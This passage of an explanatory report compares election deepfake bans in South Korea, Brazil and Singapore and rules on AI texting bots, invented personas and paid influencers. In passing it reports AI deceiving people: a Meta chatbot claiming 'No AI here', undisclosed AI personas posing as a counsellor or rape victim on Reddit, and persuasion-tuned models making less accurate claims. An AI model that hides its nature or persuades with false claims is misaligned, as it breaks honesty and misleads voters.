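The Italian candidate's cloned-voice calls would be illegal in Brazil, and in South Korea during the 90 days before an election. Both countries prohibit the clone itself, even if it is labelled, she agreed to it and it translates her words faithfully. Singapore has a similar ban, which covers online advertising and lasts only a few weeks.

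Officials can enforce a ban as soon as they decide that a recording is a prohibited imitation, whereas under a labelling rule they may have to check whether the notice came early enough, whether listeners could understand it, and whether it was still there after someone cut the clip. But a ban also applies to campaigns that are open about using a clone, and what it covers depends on how the law defines an imitation.

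| | South Korea | Brazil | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the ban covers | Realistic AI audio, images or video used to campaign | Synthetic audio or video that creates or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidate | Realistic online election advertising that shows a candidate saying or doing something they didn't |
| When | Last 90 days; a label at other times | Whole campaign, with a wider ban around voting day | From the writ calling the election to the close of polling |
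| Does the candidate's consent make it lawful? | No | No | The wording has no exception for consent |
| Who orders removal | Election commission | Electoral judges | Returning officer |
| Heaviest penalty | Seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won | Loss of candidacy or office | 12 months in jail for individuals; a fine of S$1 million for platforms |

### South Korea: 90 days without realistic AI

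In South Korea's 2022 presidential race, Yoon Suk Yeol's winning campaign openly used "AI Yoon", a video avatar of him. The Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, Deepfakes Like 'AI Yoon Seok-yeol' Banned* used the avatar to explain what lawmakers were about to prohibit. According to the newspaper's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*, lawmakers who had disagreed sharply about how far to go compromised on a complete ban on deepfake campaigning in the last 90 days before an election and compulsory labels at other times. The National Assembly passed the law in December 2023, in time for the general election the following April.

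Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act bans making, editing, distributing, screening or posting AI-generated "virtual sounds, images, or videos that are difficult to distinguish from reality" for election campaigning, in the translation by the digital-rights group Open Net Korea (2025). A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the material shows a candidate, that it contains anything false, or that the person imitated objected. A campaign would therefore break the ban by using AI to invent a satisfied shopkeeper, just as it would by cloning its opponent.

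Breaking the ban carries up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*. Leaving off the label outside the 90-day period carries an administrative fine of up to 10 million won. The National Election Commission (NEC) asks platforms to delete unlawful posts. Before the 2025 presidential election, it met companies belonging to the industry body KISO to explain the rules and ask for their cooperation, according to the same newspaper's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*.

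According to press reports, the NEC counted 388 deepfake violations in the 2024 general election and about 10,500 in the 2025 presidential election. Very few cases went beyond deletion. The commission made its first criminal complaint over deepfake campaigning during the 2025 race.

The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* reports that the accused allegedly posted pictures of candidates in prison uniform 35 times on community boards and published ten news-style videos, read by AI-generated female announcers, on YouTube channels with many subscribers. The announcers did not imitate real people, so a law limited to imitations of candidates would not have covered them.

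In December 2025, MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) described another case as the first enforcement. A local branch of the NEC in North Gyeongsang province had fined two people 5 million won each. Both claims can be true if the commission was counting only penalties it had imposed itself, since a criminal complaint only passes the case to prosecutors. The fines were probably for missing labels, because the commission can't impose the criminal penalties for breaking the ban, and the ban for the 3 June 2026 elections didn't begin until 5 March.

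The ban's start date also matters for the first candidate reported to the police before those elections. OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* (2026) dates the case to early February, a month before the ban began, so police would have had to rely on the labelling duty or on other laws, such as the one against false statements about candidates. In April the prime minister, Kim Min-seok, promised maximum penalties, according to OECD's *South Korean Government Cracks Down on AI-Generated Deepfake Election Content* (2026).

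A comparable NEC total for June 2026 is hard to find, but one dispute shows how broadly the ban can apply. Daum's *Deepfakes, real votes* reported that on 13 May someone posted a picture of a man seen from behind, in a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket, carrying shopping through a traditional market. He looked like Cho Kuk, who was standing for the party. If AI made the picture and the purpose was to win votes, posting it was a crime, even though the man's face was not visible and he was only shopping. Officials also told Daum that much of the manipulated material circulates in closed online groups, where they struggle to find it.

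### Brazil: a ban that permission doesn't lift

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes the detailed rules for each election and then judges alleged violations. It can issue them as late as 5 March of the election year, so it can respond to new technology faster than a legislature usually does.

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) introduced two rules for AI in campaigns. Article 9-B allows synthetic content if the campaign discloses that it is fabricated and which technology produced it. For audio, the disclosure must come at the start. Routine editing, logos and the usual montage of a candidate beside a party leader need no label. Article 9-C bans deepfakes, even authorised ones. It counts as a deepfake any synthetic recording, in sound or on video, that invents or changes how someone looks or sounds in order to help or harm a candidacy, whether that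 person is "living, deceased or fictitious". A still AI picture of a candidate may therefore need only a label, but a recording in her cloned voice is unlawful even if labelled.

Campaigns may use labeled chatbots and avatars to talk to voters, but these may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. A chatbot may introduce itself as "Ana's campaign assistant, an AI" but not as Ana, even if Ana approved every answer.

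Articles 9-B and 9-C are hard to reconcile when the assistant has its own name and a realistic human voice. Article 9-B allows a labelled avatar, but Article 9-C bans a synthetic voice for a fictitious person if it helps a candidate. Coura, Liz and Gomes make a similar criticism in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, arguing that the rules treat similar content inconsistently because generative AI can now create from nothing what once required altering an existing video.

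In March 2026 the court unanimously added several provisions, set out in TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026):

- From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote new AI content using the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even with a label.
- If proving manipulation would be too burdensome for the person complaining, a judge may require the person who published the content to show how they used AI and that the information is true.
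- Platforms that know of a removal order must also remove substantially identical copies without waiting for a new order.
- AI companies may not let their systems recommend or rank candidates, even when a user asks.

The 72-hour rule is wider than the deepfake ban because it also covers still images and quoted statements. The judge who drafted the changes, Kassio Nunes Marques, said the purpose was to prevent unwelcome surprises at the most critical moment. The timing makes sense because the fake Biden calls and the Slovak audio clip both appeared two days before voting.

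Removal normally begins with a court order, and a judge can set a deadline of under 24 hours for falsehoods about the voting system. During the election period, however, platforms share liability if they fail to take down unlabelled or prohibited AI content immediately, even without an order. Section 230 would prevent an American state from imposing this duty. If a platform carried a paid falsehood, the court can also make it promote a correction, free of charge, to an audience of the same size.

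Private messages are the main gap. The 2026 resolution does not cover messages that individuals send consensually, one to one or in restricted groups, which in Brazil largely means WhatsApp. Enforcement against AI companies also started slowly. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported that in April chatbots were still answering questions about who the best candidate was.

### From Taylor Swift to Jair Bolsonaro

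Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024, posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to endorse him with a local slogan. His lawyers argued that the video was obvious humour with crude editing, and that a deepfake has to look believable. The regional court sided with him. In May 2026, when Leitão had been mayor for more than a year, the TSE confirmed a fine of R$15,000 because the ban is "objective" and nobody has to show that voters could have been misled (TSE, *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118*, 2026).

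Less than four months later, the court took a position much closer to his lawyers'. At the July convention where the Liberal Party (PL) chose Flávio Bolsonaro as its presidential candidate, the party played an AI video of his father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, endorsing him. Souza and Mac Cord (2026) reported that Jair Bolsonaro's lawyers told the Supreme Court he had not authorised it. An alliance led by the Workers' Party, whose candidate was President Lula, asked the TSE for an urgent order against the video.

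On 1 September the judges refused by four votes to three. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) explains the three points they settled:

- By 4–3, a deepfake must be realistic enough to pass for a real recording.
- By 5–2, the ban applies only to election propaganda.
- By 4–3, streaming a party convention online doesn't automatically turn an endorsement made there into illegal early campaigning.

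The ruling spared the party a penalty (Coura, 2026, *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição*). It also mattered for more than 50 other cases that depended on the same ban, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). Some involved simulated endorsements, and others involved invented opinion polls.

The September test is formally compatible with the Fortaleza judgment, because it concerns how real a clip looks, and a realistic clip could still break the rule even if nobody believed it. In practice, a badly edited video of Taylor Swift would now have a good chance of escaping the ban. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the judge who wrote the Fortaleza decision, was one of the three who dissented in September. The ruling also weakened the rule's main advantage, because officials now have to judge realism,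 and seven judges looking at the same video split four to three over the test.

The penalties are also weaker in practice than on paper. Under the 2024 resolution, a candidate who uses a deepfake can lose office, but cancelling a mandate requires a fuller investigation into abuse of power. By 21 October the TSE had accepted 12 such cases from the presidential race, not all of them about AI. Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026) reported that lawyers close to the campaigns expected judgments nearer to the 2030 election. Experts also told The Rio Times that the fines are too low to deter abuse. A campaign that expects to pay R$15,000 a year and a half later may well decide that a popular video is worth the fine.

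### Singapore: a short ban that relies on the candidate's word

Singapore's Parliament passed its ban in October 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2025, before a general election on 3 May. It prohibits online election advertising that uses digitally generated or manipulated content to realistically depict a candidate saying or doing something they never said or did, according to *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections*, a summary by the digital ministry (MDDI). The technology needn't be AI, so an ordinary edit that splices two sentences together can count too.

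Singapore's ban begins when the government issues the writ for an election and ends when polling closes, a period of only 18 days in 2025. Candidates aren't formally nominated until partway through this period, so the law also protects people who have paid their election deposit and agreed to have their names published before nomination.

The returning officer, who runs the election, can order whoever posted the content to take it down. The officer can also order a social media company to remove it or an internet provider to block access, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill (No 29/2024)*. An individual who breaks the law can be fined up to S$1,000, jailed for up to 12 months, or both.

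Proving that a recording is fake can take experts days, which is too long in an 18-day campaign. Singapore instead lets a candidate who wants a clip removed declare to the returning officer that they never said or did what it shows. A candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration commits an offence and can lose their seat. Brazil shifts the burden of proof to the publisher, which works better when the publisher is a party with records than when it is an anonymous account.

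A politician caught on a genuine recording could falsely declare it a fake and have it removed until the vote, hoping that nobody will prove otherwise. The threat of losing the seat makes this risky for a candidate who expects to win, but less so for one whose campaign the recording would end anyway. The system also depends on candidates wanting the content removed, and few would complain about a flattering clone of themselves.

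Singapore's ban doesn't apply to imitations of non-candidates (Mothership, 2024). A deepfake of an election official giving the wrong polling date would fall outside it, though the country's separate law on online falsehoods could apply. According to Chin's *Bill passed to counter digitally manipulated content, deepfakes during elections* (2024), Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, presented the bill as a calibrated addition to existing election law.

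No removal order under the new law is publicly known from the 2025 campaign. The authorities had Meta block some election posts by foreigners, but under a different power.

### What the counts measure

| Election | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2024 general | Deepfake violations the commission dealt with | 388 |
| South Korea, 2025 presidential | The same | About 10,500 |
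| Brazil, 2022 general, to 1 October | Suits over disinformation and irregular digital advertising | About 3,400 |
| Brazil, 2026 general, to 1 October | The same | 9,571 |
| Singapore, 2025 general | Removal orders under the deepfake law | None known |

South Korea's figures mainly measure the commission's effort. The number of posts it finds depends on how many staff are searching, what software they use and how often they count copies of the same clip. Deepfakes surely became more common between April 2024 and June 2025 as the tools improved, but a 27-fold rise in detections is poor evidence that they became 27 times more common. Nor does it show that the ban failed, since nobody knows how many deepfakes there would have been without it.

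Spagnuolo (2026) found in *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026* that digital cases made up 11.4 percent of Brazil's election suits, up from 4.1 percent in 2022. Those shares imply about 84,000 suits in total, against about 83,000 four years earlier, so the growth was in disputes about online campaigning. Most of the digital cases concerned irregular advertising on social media and elsewhere online, including paid promotion, and many had nothing to do with AI.

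The research institute IDP and the legal database Jusbrasil made a narrower count, finding 403 electoral court decisions on deepfakes since 2020. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* led with the 356% increase. Even if all 403 decisions dated from 2026, they would be far fewer than the 9,571 suits. Parties also sue each other for tactical reasons, and the Lula and Bolsonaro campaigns were doing so constantly by the second round.

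Singapore's figure of zero is the easiest to overinterpret. The ban may have deterred people, or perhaps nobody planned a deepfake in an 18-day campaign that the governing party was widely expected to win. Candidates may also have decided that complaining would only draw attention to a clip.

Measuring deterrence would require drawing random samples of election posts in the same way before and after a ban, and comparing the share of posts in each that contain the banned content. Chauchard and Garimella's Indian study came closer to this, though they measured prevalence only once. An election commission could pay for such a survey at every election for far less than it spends on monitoring.

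### Harmless clones and the argument for speed

These bans also restrict honest speakers. AI Yoon deceived nobody, but South Korean campaigns now can't use anything like it when voters are paying most attention. In 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a US congresswoman whose illness had badly affected her speech, addressed the House through a clone of her own voice. A Brazilian candidate in her position could not use one in a campaign advert, and would have to use a plainly artificial voice or let someone else speak for her.

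The ban creates a similar problem for satire. Pictures of politicians in prison uniforms are an old joke, and the people who posted them in 2025 could have drawn them by hand without breaking Article 82-8. Open Net Korea filed a constitutional complaint against the ban that October. A US court would probably strike down a ban this broad on First Amendment grounds, as one did with California's narrower law.

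Regulators reply that other rules are too slow. Correio Braziliense (2026) argued that a forged video can reach millions of people in minutes on the eve of a vote, while court orders and corrections take longer and often can't undo the damage. India requires removal within three hours, but someone first has to decide whether the clip misleads voters. A flat ban removes that step and also stops campaigns from meeting a disclosure rule with a tiny label.

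This argument is convincing for the last few days of a campaign but much less so for the rest. With 72 hours left, there is no time to argue about whether a clip is satire, and a campaign loses little by waiting until after the vote to publish its avatar. Two months earlier, there is time to judge the clip and publish a correction, so relying on a label does less harm. Brazil's 72-hour rule is therefore easier to justify than its campaign-long ban on authorised clones. South Korea's compromise has the right structure, but 90 days is a long time to prohibit a faithful translation.

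### The four test cases under the bans

| Test case | South Korea | Brazil | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile clone | Unlawful in the last 90 days, and without a label before then | Unlawful | Unlawful online; a phone call probably falls outside the ban |
| Authorised clone | Unlawful in the last 90 days; lawful with a label before then | Unlawful | Apparently unlawful online, but the candidate won't complain |
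| AI volunteer | A realistic voice is probably unlawful in the last 90 days; texts fall outside the ban | Texts are lawful only with a label; calls are unlawful | Outside the ban |
| Invented supporters | Realistic AI photos and videos are unlawful in the last 90 days; text alone is not | Realistic AI videos are unlawful; a court can remove repeat offenders' accounts | Outside the ban |

Steve Kramer's fake Biden calls would have been illegal in South Korea and Brazil. In Brazil they would also have broken an older TSE rule that prohibits election propaganda by telemarketing at any hour. That rule also prohibits calls by the AI volunteer and the authorised clone, regardless of whose voice they use. Campaigns move to WhatsApp instead, where the propaganda rules don't cover voice messages forwarded between friends.

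Singapore's ban is the weakest of the three against phone calls and against software posing as ordinary people, because Parliament wrote it to protect candidates from online fakes. South Korea's ban is the broadest, since it covers any realistic AI-generated sound or picture used to campaign, whoever it depicts, but it doesn't cover invented personas that communicate only in text.

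## Identifying AI personas: texting bots, invented supporters and paid influencers

A text message signed "Ashley" has no voice or face and doesn't impersonate a real person, so bans on cloned candidates don't cover it. The voter who gets it may still wrongly believe that a human wrote it, that Ashley exists, and that nobody paid for it.

A campaign can hide any one of these facts without hiding the others. A TikTok influencer who secretly takes a party's money is a real person and hides only the payment. A party worker who posts as an imaginary nurse hides that the nurse doesn't exist, whether or not the worker uses software. The firm in the invented-supporters test case hides all three facts. Laws that require disclosure of one often don't cover the other two.

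### From "Ashley" to the texting bot

The first well-known AI phone volunteer disclosed more than the law required. Over a weekend in December 2023, Civox's software phoned thousands of Pennsylvanians for Shamaine Daniels, the congressional candidate mentioned in the first section. The calls began, "My name is Ashley, and I'm an artificial intelligence volunteer," according to PoliticsPA. The voice was slightly metallic, to remind people that they were talking to an AI. Civox adopted both the voice and the disclosure voluntarily, according to *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI-powered political campaign caller* (Tong and Coster, 2023). David Fish, a 63-year-old voter, told Tong and Coster that he knew instantly the caller wasn't human, and liked that it "didn't try to fool me".

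Civox's chief executive, Ilya Mouzykantskii, predicted that other companies would build AI callers that sounded almost human and not disclose it. Civox's own publicity promised calls that "feel like you're talking to an actual person", according to the Civic Tech Field Guide entry *Civox Ashley*, which lists the project as "put to rest".

When Ashley made its first calls, Tong and Coster found no federal rule that applied to it. Since the FCC's ruling two months later, calls like Ashley's to mobiles have needed the voter's consent, but texts generally haven't. This probably helps explain why the AI volunteers of 2026 mostly text. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, also pointed to the disappearance of landlines.

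### What the 2026 bots tell voters

Vendors such as Convos train their bots to answer in the candidate's style. Convos advises its clients to open with one sentence, an introduction and a question, because a voter who answers has started a conversation. Voters can then text the number at any time until the campaign ends, the company's co-founder told Deseret News (2026).

Javaid reported that Convos worked for ten campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. By July it was about halfway to that goal. Vector Political, a rival, had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Its partner Marty Santalucia said that 5 to 10 percent of people reply and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, a thousand opening texts would produce 50 to 100 replies and 5 to 20 long conversations.

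Whether voters learn they are texting a machine depends mostly on the campaign. Convos encourages its clients to mention the AI agent in the opening text, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, but nobody has published how many do. Justice told Javaid that campaigns should reveal the bot immediately, and that using one "defeats the purpose" of texting voters even with a disclaimer. He has a commercial interest in that view because he sells texting by humans, but he is right that campaign texting developed around volunteers.

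Vendors say the bots help campaigns answer more people and learn what they want. Voters have reason to care about disclosure because every reply tells the campaign something about them. People who think of a chatbot as human may be less careful about what they reveal (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 410*, 2025).

Even candidates who dislike AI use texting bots. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running a long-shot race for Congress in West Virginia, had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people don't want. He told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026) that using chatbots to text voters was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, but defended it as another way to make people feel that someone was listening to them.

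### California's bot law

Javaid reported that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell voters in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, and that New Jersey might soon require campaigns to disclose generative AI. California's statute is much narrower than that. Under California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, in force since July 2019, a person breaks the law only if all of these are true:

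- The person uses a bot to communicate online with someone in California.
- The person intends to mislead that someone about the bot's artificial identity.
- The purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication.
- The aim is to sell something or to influence a vote.

A clear and conspicuous disclosure that the account is a bot removes liability.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose an undisclosed bot texts a voter as "Ashley" and accurately describes a candidate's vote on school funding. The message misleads the voter about who is writing, but its content is accurate. A prosecutor would have a better case if the bot claimed to be a mother of two who had seen the school's leaking roof, because the invented personal details would then be part of the content.

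The definitions narrow the law further. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". A firm whose employee reads and posts each AI-written comment could argue that its accounts aren't bots. "Online" means appearing on a public-facing website or application, which may not include texts sent to a phone number. The law may therefore miss the texting bots that campaigns use most, though it covers bots that answer strangers on Instagram.

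California has an older rule for phone calls. Before a machine plays a message, a live human must introduce the call, ask whether the person agrees to hear the message, and say so if the voice is artificial. Legislators wrote the rule with prerecorded messages in mind, so it is unclear whether it applies to a conversational AI caller.

The bot law sets no fine, but the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's general law on unfair competition, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019). An article published by the business lawyers' association ABTL (2019) explained that private citizens probably can't sue. It also noted that the legislature had expected enforcement to cost tens of thousands of dollars, or less than one full-time lawyer. No action against a political bot is publicly known. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), which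 reviewed the law in July 2025, cited no case of any kind.

The bill under review would have removed the need to prove intent. A bot would have had to disclose what it was in its first communication and answer truthfully if anyone asked. Each violation would have carried a $1,000 penalty. The duty to answer truthfully matters because people can forget an opening label, and the bot can later contradict it. The committee cited tests by WIRED in which a Meta chatbot playing a chef replied "No AI here", although the app displayed a notice that AI had generated the messages.

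Microsoft supported the bill, and the Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2. The civil liberties group Oakland Privacy opposed an early version. A Senate committee shelved the bill on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The first-message duty that Javaid described is closer to this bill than to the law in force.

The rules are simpler elsewhere. The EU requires disclosure of a machine whatever its user intended, and in Brazil a bot that texts as Ace Parsi would be illegal even if it were labeled.

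### Who paid for the post

Laws on bots do not cover human influencers. In the United States, the FEC requires a "paid for by" notice on political adverts that someone places for a fee on another person's website or app. In December 2023 it declined to extend that requirement to influencers whom campaigns pay to post. Campaigns must still report the money they spend, but if a campaign hires an agency, the public report generally names the agency and not the influencers. The Federal Trade Commission's disclosure rules for endorsements cover products, so federal law requires influencers to disclose payment for endorsing a product but not for endorsing a candidate.

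In 2023 The Texas Tribune reported that a company called Influenceable was recruiting young influencers to defend Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, during his impeachment. The Texas Ethics Commission responded in June 2024 with a rule that people who take money for political posts must disclose that they were paid. The rule applies to Texas political advertising, so a candidate for the US Senate in Texas may have to disclose less to voters than a candidate for the state legislature.

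Since November 2023, the United Kingdom has required a digital imprint on some online political material. The imprint is a line giving the names and addresses of the person who promotes the material and anyone on whose behalf they publish it. Every paid political advert online needs one, whoever publishes it. Unpaid posts need one if they are election material published by or on behalf of a party, a candidate, an elected politician or a registered campaign group.

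That last condition makes the British rule unusually useful against invented supporters. If a party hired a firm to run 500 invented voters, each account's election posts would have to name the party, even though nobody had bought an advert. The FEC's rule would require nothing on the posts themselves.

| Rule | Machine disclosed? | Invented identity disclosed? | Payer disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
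| California bot law | Online bots only, and only where the user also deceives people about the content | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | Only through labels on realistic images, audio and video | No, though an AI agent must say for whom it acts |
| EU Regulation 2024/900 | No | No | Yes, on political adverts |
| FEC notices | No | No | On adverts placed for a fee, but not on influencers' posts |
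| Texas rule | No | No | Yes, including influencers |
| UK imprint | No | No | Yes, including unpaid posts on a party's behalf |

No rule in the table requires an account to use its owner's real name. The imprint requirement comes closest, because a party's name and address under an imaginary nurse's posts would show readers who is behind them.

### Romania's paid influencers

Călin Georgescu won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23 percent of the vote, after declaring that he had spent nothing on his campaign. The constitutional court annulled the election on 6 December, two days after the president declassified reports from the intelligence services.

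According to the reports, about 25,000 TikTok accounts supporting Georgescu had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and the services inferred coordination from the timing. Nearly 800 of those accounts were created in 2016 and had done little since. The reports also described an account called "bogpr" that had sent about $381,000 within a month to users who promoted Georgescu. Prosecutors later arrested the Romanian businessman they believed was behind the account.

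Influencers also took part in a campaign on FameUp, a marketplace where advertisers hire them. Following a brief, they described the ideal president without naming one, under a hashtag meaning "balance and integrity", and commenters named Georgescu. The intelligence services saw this as part of a foreign-style operation. Two weeks after the annulment, the investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money to the National Liberal Party, one of Georgescu's opponents. The party's agency said someone had changed its hashtag.

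Officials blamed Russia for the wider effort, but the payments that investigators traced publicly were Romanian. Fairly old-fashioned signs exposed them: bank transfers, a marketplace's records and accounts that became active at the same time. Most of the influencers were real people, so a law against AI personas wouldn't have covered them. A rule on disclosing who paid for the adverts would have. Romania had such a rule, but the adverts lacked the label it required.

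### How investigators found the AI personas

AI companies can detect some operations that platforms miss, because they see the instructions as well as the finished posts. OpenAI announced on 8 October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, that it had banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian campaign.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write pitches to editors. The investigators noticed that the prompts were mostly in Persian and that the users hid their location with VPNs. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) notes that one of the names, Michael Harrison, had already surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an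 Iranian campaign. OpenAI thought the pattern fitted a commercial firm working for hire but couldn't identify the firm.

The Russians used a made-up identity to run a supposed research centre in Latin America. It employed local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, so its output was largely genuine research. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, which gave OpenAI a description of their work. Some of their activity seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They also took credit for events they hadn't caused, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), so their claims of success should be discounted.

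The invented journalists reached far more people than the invented commenters. One outlet that published their articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, while the Iranians' AI-written comments drew few likes or replies. Antoniuk quoted OpenAI's conclusion that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". OpenAI's earlier *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described a China-linked actor posing online as US-based immigrants, students and mothers. OpenAI found no evidence that another Chinese operation, which attacked American data centres, had meaningful reach beyond its own activity.

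These findings come from a company reporting on the misuse of its own product, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. The method also can't detect an operator who runs an open-weight model on his own computer, because he sends no prompts to anyone.

In 2024, researchers at Clemson University found at least 686 accounts on X that more closely match the case of invented supporters. The accounts had posted more than 130,000 times that year, mostly replies supporting Donald Trump and Republican Senate candidates. They first used OpenAI's models, then switched to an open-weight model with fewer restrictions. The researchers could show that software was writing the posts but not who was running it, so it was unclear whether a campaign had paid for the posts or whether the operator was American.

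Investigators can learn a lot from an operator's carelessness, as a news site called Acutus shows. In April 2026 an advocacy group received an interview request from "Michael Chen", a reporter whom Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, couldn't find anywhere else. Johnston ran the site's 94 articles through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, which classed 69 percent as fully AI-generated, 28 percent as partly so and three articles as human-written. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's public code supported the result. It contained a button for generating drafts and a field of suggested questions for an "AI interviewer". Editing records showed that a full review of a typical article took 44 seconds from the first correction to the last.

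Several articles favoured Republican Senate candidates. Johnston connected the site to a Republican public relations firm and, less directly, to a political committee funded largely by OpenAI's president and an OpenAI investor. He produced no record of payment, and Landymore called the links to OpenAI circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*.

| Operation | Who found it | Main signs | Who was behind it |
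|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian TikTok accounts, 2024 | Intelligence services | Sudden, simultaneous activity; payments | Officials blamed Russia; the known payer was Romanian |
| Romanian influencer campaign, 2024 | Tax authority and Snoop | Payment records | A rival party's money |
| Pro-Republican accounts on X, 2024 | Clemson University | Coordinated, AI-written replies | Unknown |
| Invented journalists, 2025–26 | OpenAI | Persian prompts, VPNs | Iranian, possibly for hire |
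| Latin American research centre, 2026 | OpenAI | Russian prompts, internal reports | Russian |
| Acutus, 2026 | Johnston | AI detector, exposed code | American; client unproven |

### Can people recognise a persona, and does it persuade them?

Voters can't be expected to identify AI personas themselves. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a study by Radivojevic and colleagues in which most of the 1,000 participants couldn't tell social media posts by bots from those by humans. Texting with a bot doesn't reliably expose it either. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people text with a human and a model at once for five minutes, then pick the human. GPT-4.5 passed as the human 73 percent of the time when instructed to play a particular kind of young person, compared with 36 percent without that persona. This is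 worrying because campaigns can write such a persona in a paragraph.

Unlike those participants, users of Reddit's forum Change My View weren't told that a machine was present when University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there over several months, some in the persona of a trauma counsellor or a rape victim. The researchers' draft paper reported that users never raised the possibility of AI, and that the comments changed minds several times as often as human ones did. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and the researchers dropped plans to publish after the outcry. The unpublished study is weak evidence on persuasion, particularly as some of the other commenters may also have been bots, but it is good evidence that people don't notice AI personas when they aren't looking for them.

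Better-designed experiments have measured how far an AI conversation moves opinions. Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), assigned 2,306 Americans to chat with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump about two months before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of adverts tested in the two previous presidential elections. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around ten points among opposition voters.

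*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. The models shifted opinions by 9.4 points on average, and one tuned to be as persuasive as possible shifted them by 15.9. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point, so a bot doesn't need a detailed profile of the voter. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message of about 200 words. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

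AI influenced participants in Lin's experiments even though they knew they were talking to it. A disclosure rule protects voters' right to know whether a machine is texting them, but it does little to stop good arguments, or confident false ones, from persuading them.

A texting campaign could persuade far fewer people than the laboratory figures suggest, because researchers paid participants to keep talking. At Vector Political's rates, 5 to 20 of every 1,000 people texted have a long exchange. If each of them moved by Lin's 3.9 points, the average shift across all 1,000 would be 0.02 to 0.08 points, and many of those who chat for ten messages probably support the candidate already. Chen and colleagues tried to account for this problem in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025). They estimated that a chatbot would cost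 $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against about $100 for traditional methods, but found traditional campaigning much easier to scale. AI prices have fallen steeply since then, but getting strangers to reply has not become any easier.

### Accounts that break no election law

Suppose a retired man in Ohio runs 200 accounts on X as imaginary local voters, using a free model to write posts that he reads and publishes himself. He is unpaid and has no contact with any campaign, and the FEC exempts unpaid political activity online by individuals. He doesn't clone voices, make phone calls or impersonate candidates, so rules on those don't apply. California's law probably doesn't cover him, because a person publishes each post. Britain's imprint rule wouldn't apply, since he isn't posting for a party or candidate. In the EU, the exemption for personal use would probably cover the fake profile photographs.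 X could close the accounts under its own rules, but he would have broken no election law unless the posts did something unlawful, such as deceiving people about how to vote.

The rules that apply depend on who paid him. If a foreign government did, federal law on foreign spending in elections would apply. If an American campaign did, it would have to report the money, though he still wouldn't have to put a notice on his posts. Investigators therefore can't tell whether an account is illegal until they know who is behind it, and the Clemson researchers couldn't find out who was behind the 686 accounts they examined.

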